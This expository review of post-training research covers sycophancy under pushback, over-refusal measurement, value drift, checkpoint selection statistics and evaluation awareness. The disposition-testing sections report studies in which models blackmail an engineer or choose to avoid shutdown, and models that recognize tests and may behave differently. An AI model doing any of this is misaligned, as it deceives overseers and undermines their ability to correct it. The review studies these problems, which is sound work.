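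*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of DPO on the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The share of correct answers the model abandoned under pushback rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through RLVR. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with one objection from a list of 11. SycEval used harsher, repeated arguments, and the SFT model already abandoned correct answers so often under them that DPO may have had less room to make a difference.

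The cause was probably the choice of models that wrote the preference pairs. In half of Olmo 3's pairs, a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on this test. Training on only these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped gave 0.6%. Reading the preference data would not have revealed the problem, because a search of the full dataset found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

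Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly after its original DPO stage, which used answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint but replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Testing the checkpoint therefore can't predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall after DPO.

### Influence, firmness and individual questions

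The rate at which a model changes its answers combines how strongly the user influences it with how firmly it held the answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of the model's own answer and $p(x)$ that of the answer the user suggests. The model's lead before the suggestion is

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose one checkpoint gives the correct option 60% and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 0.69, and another gives them 95% and 2%, a gap of 3.86. A push of 2 changes the answer of only the less certain checkpoint, although the user influenced both equally. A lower rate after preference learning may therefore mean only that the model has become surer of everything, including its mistakes.

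The 13 checkpoints also showed that two kinds of sycophancy start at different stages of training. Base models already gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and more weight if it was attributed to a professor. But the base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept a stated answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In Olmo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model.

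A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. To control for this, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave each model a moral question and a ready-made verdict, then had the user either object or make an irrelevant remark. At the end of its first pretraining phase, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after the irrelevant remark, so only the additional changes after an objection count as sycophancy.

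Across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, this additional rate rose at different stages in different models. In Apertus v1 8B, an open model, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 10 percentage points in the base model, 27 after SFT and 30 in the final model. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect grew from 24 to 59 points before SFT, within 2,000 steps of instruction data entering base training. Later training changed sycophancy by about 15 points or less, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in the reasoning version.

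A stable average can hide changes in which questions a model yields on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly the final Olmo 3 Instruct model would yield on each question. They first used a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining prediction error was removed by adding its answers under pressure. The SFT checkpoint's answers under pressure removed 53% of this error, and the DPO checkpoint's removed 92%. For the reasoning version, the SFT checkpoint's removed 89%. The questions a model yields on after SFT are therefore a useful guide to where the final model may fail, but developers also need to retest the other questions.

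### Why a refusal rate needs a counterpart

A safety test usually gives the model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. An incoherent answer may also count as safe if the grader looks only for harmful content, which is a particular risk with early SFT checkpoints. The test therefore also needs to include harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?", and count how many the model wrongly refuses.

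The two rates together can separate the ability to recognize harm from a general readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory, which Laubrock applies to other judgments by language models, offers one measure:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ converts each share to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores zero. The following figures are invented.

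| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 88% |
| Harmless requests refused | 40% | 5% |
| $d'$ | 1.90 | 2.82 |

Judged by refusal rate alone, A is better. But if A were made willing enough to answer that it refused only 5% of the harmless requests, the same model of judgment implies that it would refuse only about 60% of the harmful ones. B may therefore be the better starting point if later training can make it somewhat more cautious. For immediate release, the choice depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one, so $d'$ shouldn't replace the two rates.

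An interpretability team at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, trained them on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later training stages. The SFT models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and refused harmless ones about as often as the production models did. Results were also similar on several other tests, including one that measured cheating on programming tasks.

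This is strong evidence that SFT largely set these rates for the two Gemini models, though the team warns against extending this finding to other families. Similar averages don't mean the same prompts failed, as the sycophancy results show. SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier preference learning, since Yang and colleagues point out that models which had already been through it wrote many of the SFT answers in open datasets.

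A fault can be hard to remove even when developers know that SFT produced it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that deleting SFT examples with an undesirable property often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who removes refusals from the data because a model refuses too often should therefore test whether the retrained checkpoint still does.

### Testing stated values

Questions about immigration or abortion have no answer key, so researchers measure which position a model takes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, selected 550 questions on 11 topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the classification in 92% of cases. Averaging over the questions on a topic $T$ gives a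 model's value $v(T)_s$ for each stance $s$, and the drift during a training stage is

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

The SFT data had a large effect, even though it was not designed to teach political values. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. The changes matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

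The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and concluded that preference learning changed values little, which is true of many of their results but not all. Support for action on climate change rose by 27 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and by 20 with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO changed that support by only 1 point, but it increased opposition to immigration by 10 points.

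Bhatia and colleagues thought values changed little because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. To test this, they wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO by 15, and PPO by almost nothing. PPO changed the model more when the drift penalty was weaker. Preference learning can change values substantially when the paired answers differ in values, but the size of the change also depends on the algorithm and its settings.

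Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained models on mixtures from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. If a model matches group 1 on $n_1$ questions and group 2 on $n_2$, its agreement score is

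$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. If 80% of the data reflects group 1 but the model scores 0.95, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. On questions whose meaning the training data covered, every training sequence amplified the imbalance on average when models answered directly. Letting them reason first largely removed the amplification, but they still favored one group.

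The study also tested whether later training could undo a preference learned in SFT. It used 11 SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. More SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them back to 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, and the most extreme versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt, couldn't restore balance from some starting checkpoints with any mixture. A strong imbalance found after SFT is therefore easier to correct with more SFT than with preference learning.

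Models with similar final scores can differ in how stable those scores are. When Liu and colleagues tried to override a Republican preference during use, models that had been neutral after their first training stage changed 10% of their answers, while models that had leaned Republican from the start changed 2%.

Together, the studies suggest that SFT often sets a model's stated values and refusal rates, and that preference learning changes whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. That difference may not be visible in any single pair, as the sycophancy results show. Calibration is less likely to survive preference learning, because a training stage can make a model more confident in its answers even if nobody selected for confidence.

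### From a good score to a good disposition

A high score is only indirect evidence that a model has a good disposition, meaning that it behaves well in situations nobody tested. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured conduct with 4,174 short scenarios in which a model chooses between a responsible action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. They reversed the order of the options to control for position. A base model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the harmful action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary base model. After both models went through identical SFT and DPO, the one trained on the extra stories chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model on the same test.

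A test score is even weaker evidence of a model's disposition when the model has been trained on the same type of scenario. Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests put a model in a fictional situation where harmful conduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, would help it reach its goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated similar scenarios and used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misconduct on three such tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

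Neither result meant that the model had become safer in general. Training on these scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers considered this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to prevent it.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This dataset looked much less like the test and was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like scenarios, but it improved the test score just as much, and the resulting model did best in the audits. A low rate of misconduct on the test can therefore come from either a broad improvement or training on similar cases, which the score alone can't distinguish.

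These experiments used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4, apparently starting from the finished assistant, so they didn't measure an ordinary checkpoint between SFT and preference learning. Kutasov and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model with different SFT data, three of them after extra training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the advantages of the extra documents and better SFT data persisted.

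Developers should keep some tests completely separate from the SFT data, including any synthetic examples that imitate those tests. If they write training data to fix a failure on one test, they should check the fix on situations with a different setting and structure, because changing only the names and details in the same story is not enough.

### When a model recognizes the test

A test that never influenced the training data can still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Cues include artificial stories, standard question formats, and implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. This does not require a plan to deceive, since the model may have learned during training to answer exam-like prompts differently from ordinary requests.

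*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested whether the Olmo 3 models internally distinguish benchmark prompts from real user requests. A linear probe could separate the two in the base models. It worked better after SFT, and its performance changed little in the later stages. Benchmark prompts also differ from user requests in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

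The models rarely mentioned being tested. The table gives the share of answers in which a judge found any sign of it.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The probe's output for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the answer mentioned a test. Searching a model's answers for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation" will therefore miss some cases where the model internally distinguishes a test from normal use. The study doesn't show how often this distinction changes the model's behavior. A developer can investigate this by running the same task with and without a suspected cue. A consistent difference in behavior shows that the cue matters, but finding no difference rules out only that cue.

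Varying the tests makes the score depend less on any one recognizable format, and making them realistic removes obvious signs of an evaluation. Google DeepMind also used automated graders to check answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts, which are about as realistic as inputs can be. But the team expects many of the problems the graders reported to be false alarms, and ordinary requests seldom give a model a serious opportunity to do harm. Tests of rare, dangerous situations have to be staged, so they will probably still contain some signs that they are tests.

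Realism also can't make up for a small sample. If a checkpoint behaves well in all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or about 100 failures in 10,000 similar situations. Even this limit assumes the model behaves the same in use as it did in the test.

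## Which measure picks the better checkpoint from a training run?

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints from an SFT run and wants the one that gives the best answers now, regardless of how later training might change it. Validation loss is the easiest measure to compute, because it only requires running each checkpoint over existing text. Scoring generated answers takes more work, since every checkpoint has to write answers and a program or a judge has to grade them. The developer can also skip both and keep the last checkpoint. Once a run makes several passes over its data, scoring generated answers usually picks a better checkpoint than loss does, but it is much less clear that it improves on keeping the last one.

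### Why the loss can get worse while the answers improve

The validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the one answer in each held-out example. Users see only what the model writes, which may be a different answer that is just as good.

Suppose there are five equally good ways to begin the explanation of the moon landing, each starting with a different token, and the held-out example is equally likely to use any of them. An early checkpoint gives each token a probability of 20%, so its loss on the first token is 1.61. A later checkpoint gives one token 96% and the others 1% each, so its average loss is $0.2 \times 0.04 + 0.8 \times 4.61 = 3.69$. The loss more than doubled, although the later checkpoint's answers begin just as well. The later checkpoint has lost variety, which can matter for further training but not for a user who reads a single answer.

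The loss also gives little weight to the tokens that decide whether an answer is right. If a checkpoint raises the probability of the crucial digit in a 200-token solution from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.011. A slightly worse match to the example's wording can cancel that out. Each prediction also follows the example's earlier tokens rather than the model's own, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

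In an extreme case, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, 2024) trained base models for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on only 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was almost zero. The models then continued other texts, always choosing the most probable token, and people compared the results with the original human-written continuations. The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss on the original texts from 2.57 to 4.63, but people rated 42.9% of its longer continuations at least as good as the original, up from 25.6%.

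The average probability of the model's top token had risen from 48% to 74%, and it stayed high even when the original text continued differently. In one example, the retrained model gave "United" a probability of 92.8% after "Manchester", where the text had "City". This prediction raises the loss sharply, even though "United" is a good continuation.

Much of the improvement came from less repetition. Base models often repeat themselves when they always choose the top token, and random sampling alone raised the original model's score to 38.5%. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) traces the effect of the extra training to a change in how the model ranks possible tokens. Greater confidence in the same choices wouldn't explain the effect, because that alone wouldn't change the top token. Both studies concern open-ended text continuation, so they show that loss and quality can move in opposite directions,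 but not how often this happens in SFT.

### What happened in InstructGPT and LIMA

When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), the validation loss of their SFT models rose after one epoch. They still trained for 16 epochs because the extra training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. The human ratings are more convincing evidence, since a reward model can give high scores for superficial features of an answer.

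Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in *LIMA* with much less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. During training, the model's loss on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, and so did the helpfulness grades that GPT-3.5 gave the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. A set that small can identify a bad checkpoint, but it can't reliably separate two similar ones, because the standard error of a win rate on 50 prompts is about 7 percentage points.

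*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) gives scores for every epoch of one run, so we can see which checkpoint each rule would have chosen. The run fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs. After each epoch, the researchers measured the loss and a length-controlled win rate on 100 held-out prompts. They also report the win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Both win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo.

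| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The loss was lowest after epoch 2, when the AlpacaEval win rate was about half of what it later became. The researchers chose epoch 11, which had the highest win rate on the 100 prompts. The last checkpoint scored one point higher than epoch 11 on AlpacaEval, a difference well within the margin of error.

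GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favored the later checkpoints because their style resembled its own. That probably doesn't explain all of the rise in their scores, because the human ratings of InstructGPT also improved long after the loss had stopped falling.

### When the loss is a good guide

The strongest evidence in favor of loss comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. All three work for Baseten, a vendor that fine-tunes models for customers, and they used data from four customer tasks: technical documentation, security, leasing and customer support. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples for one epoch with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights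 and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-5.5 graded each model's output on 200 test inputs from the task it was trained on.

With the model, task and training method fixed, the rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better grade. Loss was therefore a useful guide for choosing the learning rate and batch size, though a fairly weak one for Qwen with full fine-tuning. In two of the four tasks in that group, loss and grade were almost unrelated, perhaps because the eight runs for each task had very similar losses.

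The way Baseten built its data probably makes loss look like a better guide to quality than it would be elsewhere. A model drafted each training answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluation then graded the fine-tuned models, so imitating the training answers more closely was almost the same as doing better on the test. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't independent of the training data and treat its grades as a measure of fit to the task. Ordinary SFT data contains good and mediocre answers in many styles, so a lower loss on it is weaker evidence of quality.

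Loss was also a poor guide across model families. Before any fine-tuning, models with a lower loss tended to get better grades within the Qwen family and within the Llama family, but the correlation across all nine models was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse grades. The families also split text into tokens differently, which makes their average loss per token hard to compare. Loss is therefore an unreliable way to choose between SFT models built on different base models.

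The result changed when O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. In every case, the loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs. By eight epochs it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the grades had stayed level or improved. A plausible explanation is that a high loss within a single epoch mostly means the model hasn't learned the data well, while after several epochs it may mean the model has become too sure of one way of answering, as in the example with five openings.

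A model could score well on the trained task while getting worse at others. After fine-tuning on the support data, one Qwen model scored 0.73 on IFEval at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with further epochs in about half the cases. The 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 before this fine-tuning, which suggests that they had already learned to follow instructions and were losing some of that ability. A true base model has less of that ability to lose, but the developer still needs a test outside the main training task.

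Loss can be a poor measure of this kind of damage. Two eight-epoch runs on the support data ended with almost the same loss, 0.13 and 0.14, but scored 0.15 and 0.39 on IFEval. The first run kept its learning rate constant, while the second lowered it gradually. This was only one pair of runs, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

O'Neill and colleagues also measured flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Among models with similar losses, flatness did not reliably help predict the task grade. Flatter models tended to keep more of their general ability to follow instructions, most clearly when the researchers changed the training algorithm.

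### Does choosing by answers beat keeping the last checkpoint?

A rule for choosing checkpoints can beat validation loss and still not justify the extra evaluation, because keeping the last checkpoint requires none. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked separately whether more validation data improves the choice, whether choosing by generated answers beats choosing by loss, and whether it beats keeping the last checkpoint.

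Their main analysis used 60 completed mathematics runs in 19 configurations, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families of up to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained on about 2,700 examples, for roughly three epochs in most cases and nine in the longest. The researchers had saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10 to 31 candidates per run. They applied each of these rules to the same candidates:

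- **Generated accuracy:** choose the checkpoint that gets the most validation questions right when it writes its own answers.
- **Agreement:** for each question, find the most common answer among all the checkpoints, then choose the checkpoint that gives this answer most often. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers.
- **Loss:** choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

Each rule used between 32 and about 310 validation examples. The researchers then measured the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions, 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) or 500 from MATH. Let $A(c)$ be the test accuracy of checkpoint $c$, $c_r(n)$ the checkpoint that rule $r$ selects with $n$ validation examples, and $c_{\text{last}}$ the last checkpoint. The three comparisons are

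$$G_r(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(c_r(n))\big] - A(c_{\text{last}})$$

$$H_r(n) = G_r(n) - G_{\text{loss}}(n), \qquad D_r = G_r(n_{\text{all}}) - G_r(32)$$

The expectation averages over samples of $n$ validation examples and over ties. $G_r$ is the gain over the last checkpoint, $H_r$ is the gain over choosing by loss, and $D_r$ is the gain from using all $n_{\text{all}}$ validation examples instead of 32.

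Chang and colleagues planned this analysis after completing the mathematics runs, which left some room for choices that happened to favor a result. They therefore fixed a plan in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with 1,024 questions for validation and 4,000 for testing. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Mathematics, generated accuracy | Mathematics, agreement | Commonsense, generated accuracy | Commonsense, agreement |
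|---|---|---|---|---|
| All validation examples instead of 32 | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) |
| Instead of choosing by loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) |
| Instead of keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

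In mathematics, the checkpoint chosen by generated answers scored 0.71 points higher than the one chosen by loss, or about nine more correct answers on the GSM8K test. Almost all of this gap arose because the checkpoint chosen by loss was 0.70 points worse than the run's final checkpoint. The one chosen by generated answers was about as good as the final checkpoint.

It remains unclear whether selecting a checkpoint improves on using the last one. The two rules may still differ, since the mathematics interval allows for an average gain or loss of about a third of a point. The mean gain was positive in 9 of the 19 configurations and negative in 10, so a developer with one particular model and dataset could gain or lose more than the average suggests.

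To check whether their small validation set was to blame, the researchers chose checkpoints again from 12 of the existing GSM8K runs, this time with 1,024 new validation questions. Using all 1,024 instead of 32 raised the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.40 points. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points but still uncertain, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34. Even the 0.45-point advantage over choosing by loss was uncertain in this smaller group of runs.

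These results come from small-data SFT with fixed training lengths, and every score was based on matching an exact answer. An explanation for a six-year-old has no exact answer to match, and its quality may change differently during training. In the *Instruct-SkillMix* run, choosing the checkpoint by loss lowered the win rate by about 13 points, far more than it lowered accuracy in the results above. The last checkpoint also did well in that run, but one run isn't enough to conclude that this is usual for open-ended helpfulness.

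Keeping the last checkpoint also works only if the run has a sensible length. The last checkpoint of an eight-epoch run may follow general instructions much worse than the last checkpoint of a two-epoch run. The learning rate may matter too. Chang and colleagues lowered it steadily during training, so the smallest updates came last. A run stopped halfway, with the learning rate still high, might end on a worse checkpoint.

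### How much of the best score is luck?

Choosing the highest of many scores favors checkpoints that happened to do well on the test. Suppose $k$ checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, roughly normal errors with the same standard error. On average, the best score is then too high by

$$\text{excess} = \text{SE} \times e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For a true win rate of 50% on 500 prompts without ties, the standard error is 2.24 points. With ten checkpoints, $e_{10}$ is 1.54, so the winner looks about 3.4 points better than it is.

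| Equally good checkpoints | $e_k$ | Average excess with 500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.6 points |

The best score tends to rise as a developer saves more checkpoints, even when none of them is an improvement. The top checkpoint's 95% interval can then look like ordinary evidence of quality if the developer forgets how many checkpoints were compared.

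The errors are independent only if each checkpoint answers a different set of prompts. Developers normally give all checkpoints the same ones, which reduces the excess. If the set happens to be easy, every score goes up together, and this doesn't help any one checkpoint win. Only the errors that differ between checkpoints can change the ranking. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess becomes

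$$\text{excess} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times e_k$$

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 3.4 points to 2.4, and one of 0.8 reduces them to 1.5. Neighboring checkpoints often give similar answers, so a high correlation is plausible, but sampling the answers randomly lowers it.

Shared prompts also lead to a better choice when the checkpoints differ in true quality. If the true qualities of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring checkpoint on separate prompts looks about 3.8 points better than the average checkpoint but is actually 0.6 points better. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.8, it looks 2.2 points better and is actually 1.1 points better.

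Chang and colleagues measured this error in 75 real runs. They split each test set in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. A developer who looked only at the first number would have concluded that choosing by accuracy clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint.

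In a similar example, the checkpoints from epoch 7 onward in the *Instruct-SkillMix* run had an average win rate of 44.3% on the 100 held-out prompts, while the chosen checkpoint, from epoch 11, scored 52.8%. On AlpacaEval, the same checkpoints averaged 29.7% and the chosen one scored 29.8%. Most of the 8.5-point lead on the held-out prompts was probably luck, although a real advantage there might not fully carry over to AlpacaEval because the prompts differ.

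A fresh test set removes the excess because its errors had no influence on the choice of checkpoint. A checkpoint that won by luck on the first 500 prompts is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the next 500, so its new score is right on average. That score still has the usual margin of error, about ±4.4 points for a win rate near 50%, and retesting doesn't improve a poor choice. The developer also has to choose the checkpoint before seeing the new results. If they tested all ten on the fresh prompts and switched to the new winner, those prompts would become part of the selection, and the best score would again be too high.

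## Does the best-scoring checkpoint make the best start for preference learning?

A few studies have directly tested which checkpoint makes the best start by putting several through the same preference stage, using DPO or a similar method, and comparing the results. They usually compared only a handful of starting points. In ordinary chat training, lighter SFT tended to give the better start, but on one specialized task more SFT kept helping.

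### The checkpoint with the lowest loss

In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of SFT checkpoint substantially affects the final model, and that the common practice of choosing the one with the lowest validation loss often fails. They attribute this to a conflict between the two stages, because SFT teaches a model to imitate, while preference learning needs it to tell better answers from worse ones. They propose RewardRank, a measure that requires no training and estimates how closely a checkpoint already matches the preference objective. Starting from the checkpoint selected by RewardRank raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms.

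A relative gain of that size would turn a win rate of 15% into about 25%. It is also the largest gain they report, so a typical one may be much smaller. The result is evidence against choosing a checkpoint by its loss, but it doesn't show whether shorter or longer SFT is better, because a better checkpoint could come before or after the one with the lowest loss.

The 67.6% comes from the recipe in *Zephyr* (2023), which many later studies reuse. It fine-tunes Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 (UltraChat), then applies DPO to UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with answers from various models and ratings from GPT-4. None of the answers come from the SFT model. Some SFT was necessary, since DPO applied directly to the base model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.64 for one epoch of SFT alone and 7.00 for one epoch of SFT followed by one of DPO. But one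 epoch of SFT was enough. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and when SFT ran for longer than one epoch, extra DPO made the results worse.

Loss may still be useful for rejecting a very poor start. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters with SFT and then RLHF on three collections of text. They recommend starting RLHF only if the SFT model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) is below 20, which corresponds to a loss below about 3.0. Their SFT models had losses from 1.7 to 4.7, a far wider range than neighboring checkpoints normally have, and they varied the model and the text at the same time. Their threshold is therefore useful for excluding a model that barely writes coherent text, but not for choosing between two fluent checkpoints.

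### A small difference after SFT and a large one after DPO

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, varied the SFT learning rate and kept the DPO settings the same. They again used UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Base model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.00002 (usual) | 5.7% | 15.6% |
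| Mistral 7B | 0.000001 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00002 (usual) | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.000005 | 6.3% | 19.4% |

A developer who compared only the two Mistral SFT models would have had little reason to prefer either. Their scores differ by one point, and with 805 prompts the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±2.4 points if we treat the scores as separate experiments. After DPO, the difference is 5.9 points, which is larger than its margin of about ±3.8.

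Some of this apparent growth comes from the percentage scale, because AlpacaEval's opponent is much stronger than either SFT model. On the Elo scale, the Mistral model with the smaller learning rate still increased its lead from about 30 points to 68, and the Llama model increased its lead from about 15 to 24.

The models with the usual learning rate were public checkpoints from another team, so differences in training code may have contributed to the results. The smaller rate also didn't help on every test. When SimPO was used instead of DPO, Llama's win rate was higher with the smaller rate (28.5%, compared with 23.5%), but Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another prompted comparison, was lower (14.9%, compared with 22.6%). SimPO has no reference model, so the SFT model could affect these results only by supplying the starting weights.

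Wang and colleagues think the smaller learning rate helps because it keeps the SFT model closer to the base model. The ordinary SFT loss has no penalty for moving away from it. They therefore tried two other losses that do limit the movement. One of them maximizes

$$u - \tfrac{1}{4}u^2$$

where $u$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the example answer has become than it was under the base model, plus a correction term. The slope of this expression is $1 - u/2$, so the push towards the example weakens as $u$ grows and disappears at $u = 2$. The ordinary loss would keep pushing.

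For both base models, SFT with either of these losses gave a lower win rate than SFT with the ordinary loss at the small learning rate, but a higher win rate after DPO. The largest gain was for Mistral, which scored 6.5% instead of 6.7% after SFT and 23.6% instead of 21.5% after DPO. None of the four differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the two for each base model share a baseline. These are still the clearest cases here of a lower-scoring SFT model leading to a better final model.

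The same researchers also ran DPO from checkpoints saved early in SFT. Results improved quickly across the first checkpoints, and the researchers concluded that SFT had provided its main benefit for DPO by about step 150. At 128 examples per step, that is roughly a tenth of one pass through UltraChat.

### A task where longer SFT kept helping

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) studied a harder task, the detection of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and reached a different conclusion. Their main score requires a model to identify a known vulnerability and to recognize that it is gone from the patched version. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 for up to five epochs, then started preference learning from checkpoints saved at different epochs.

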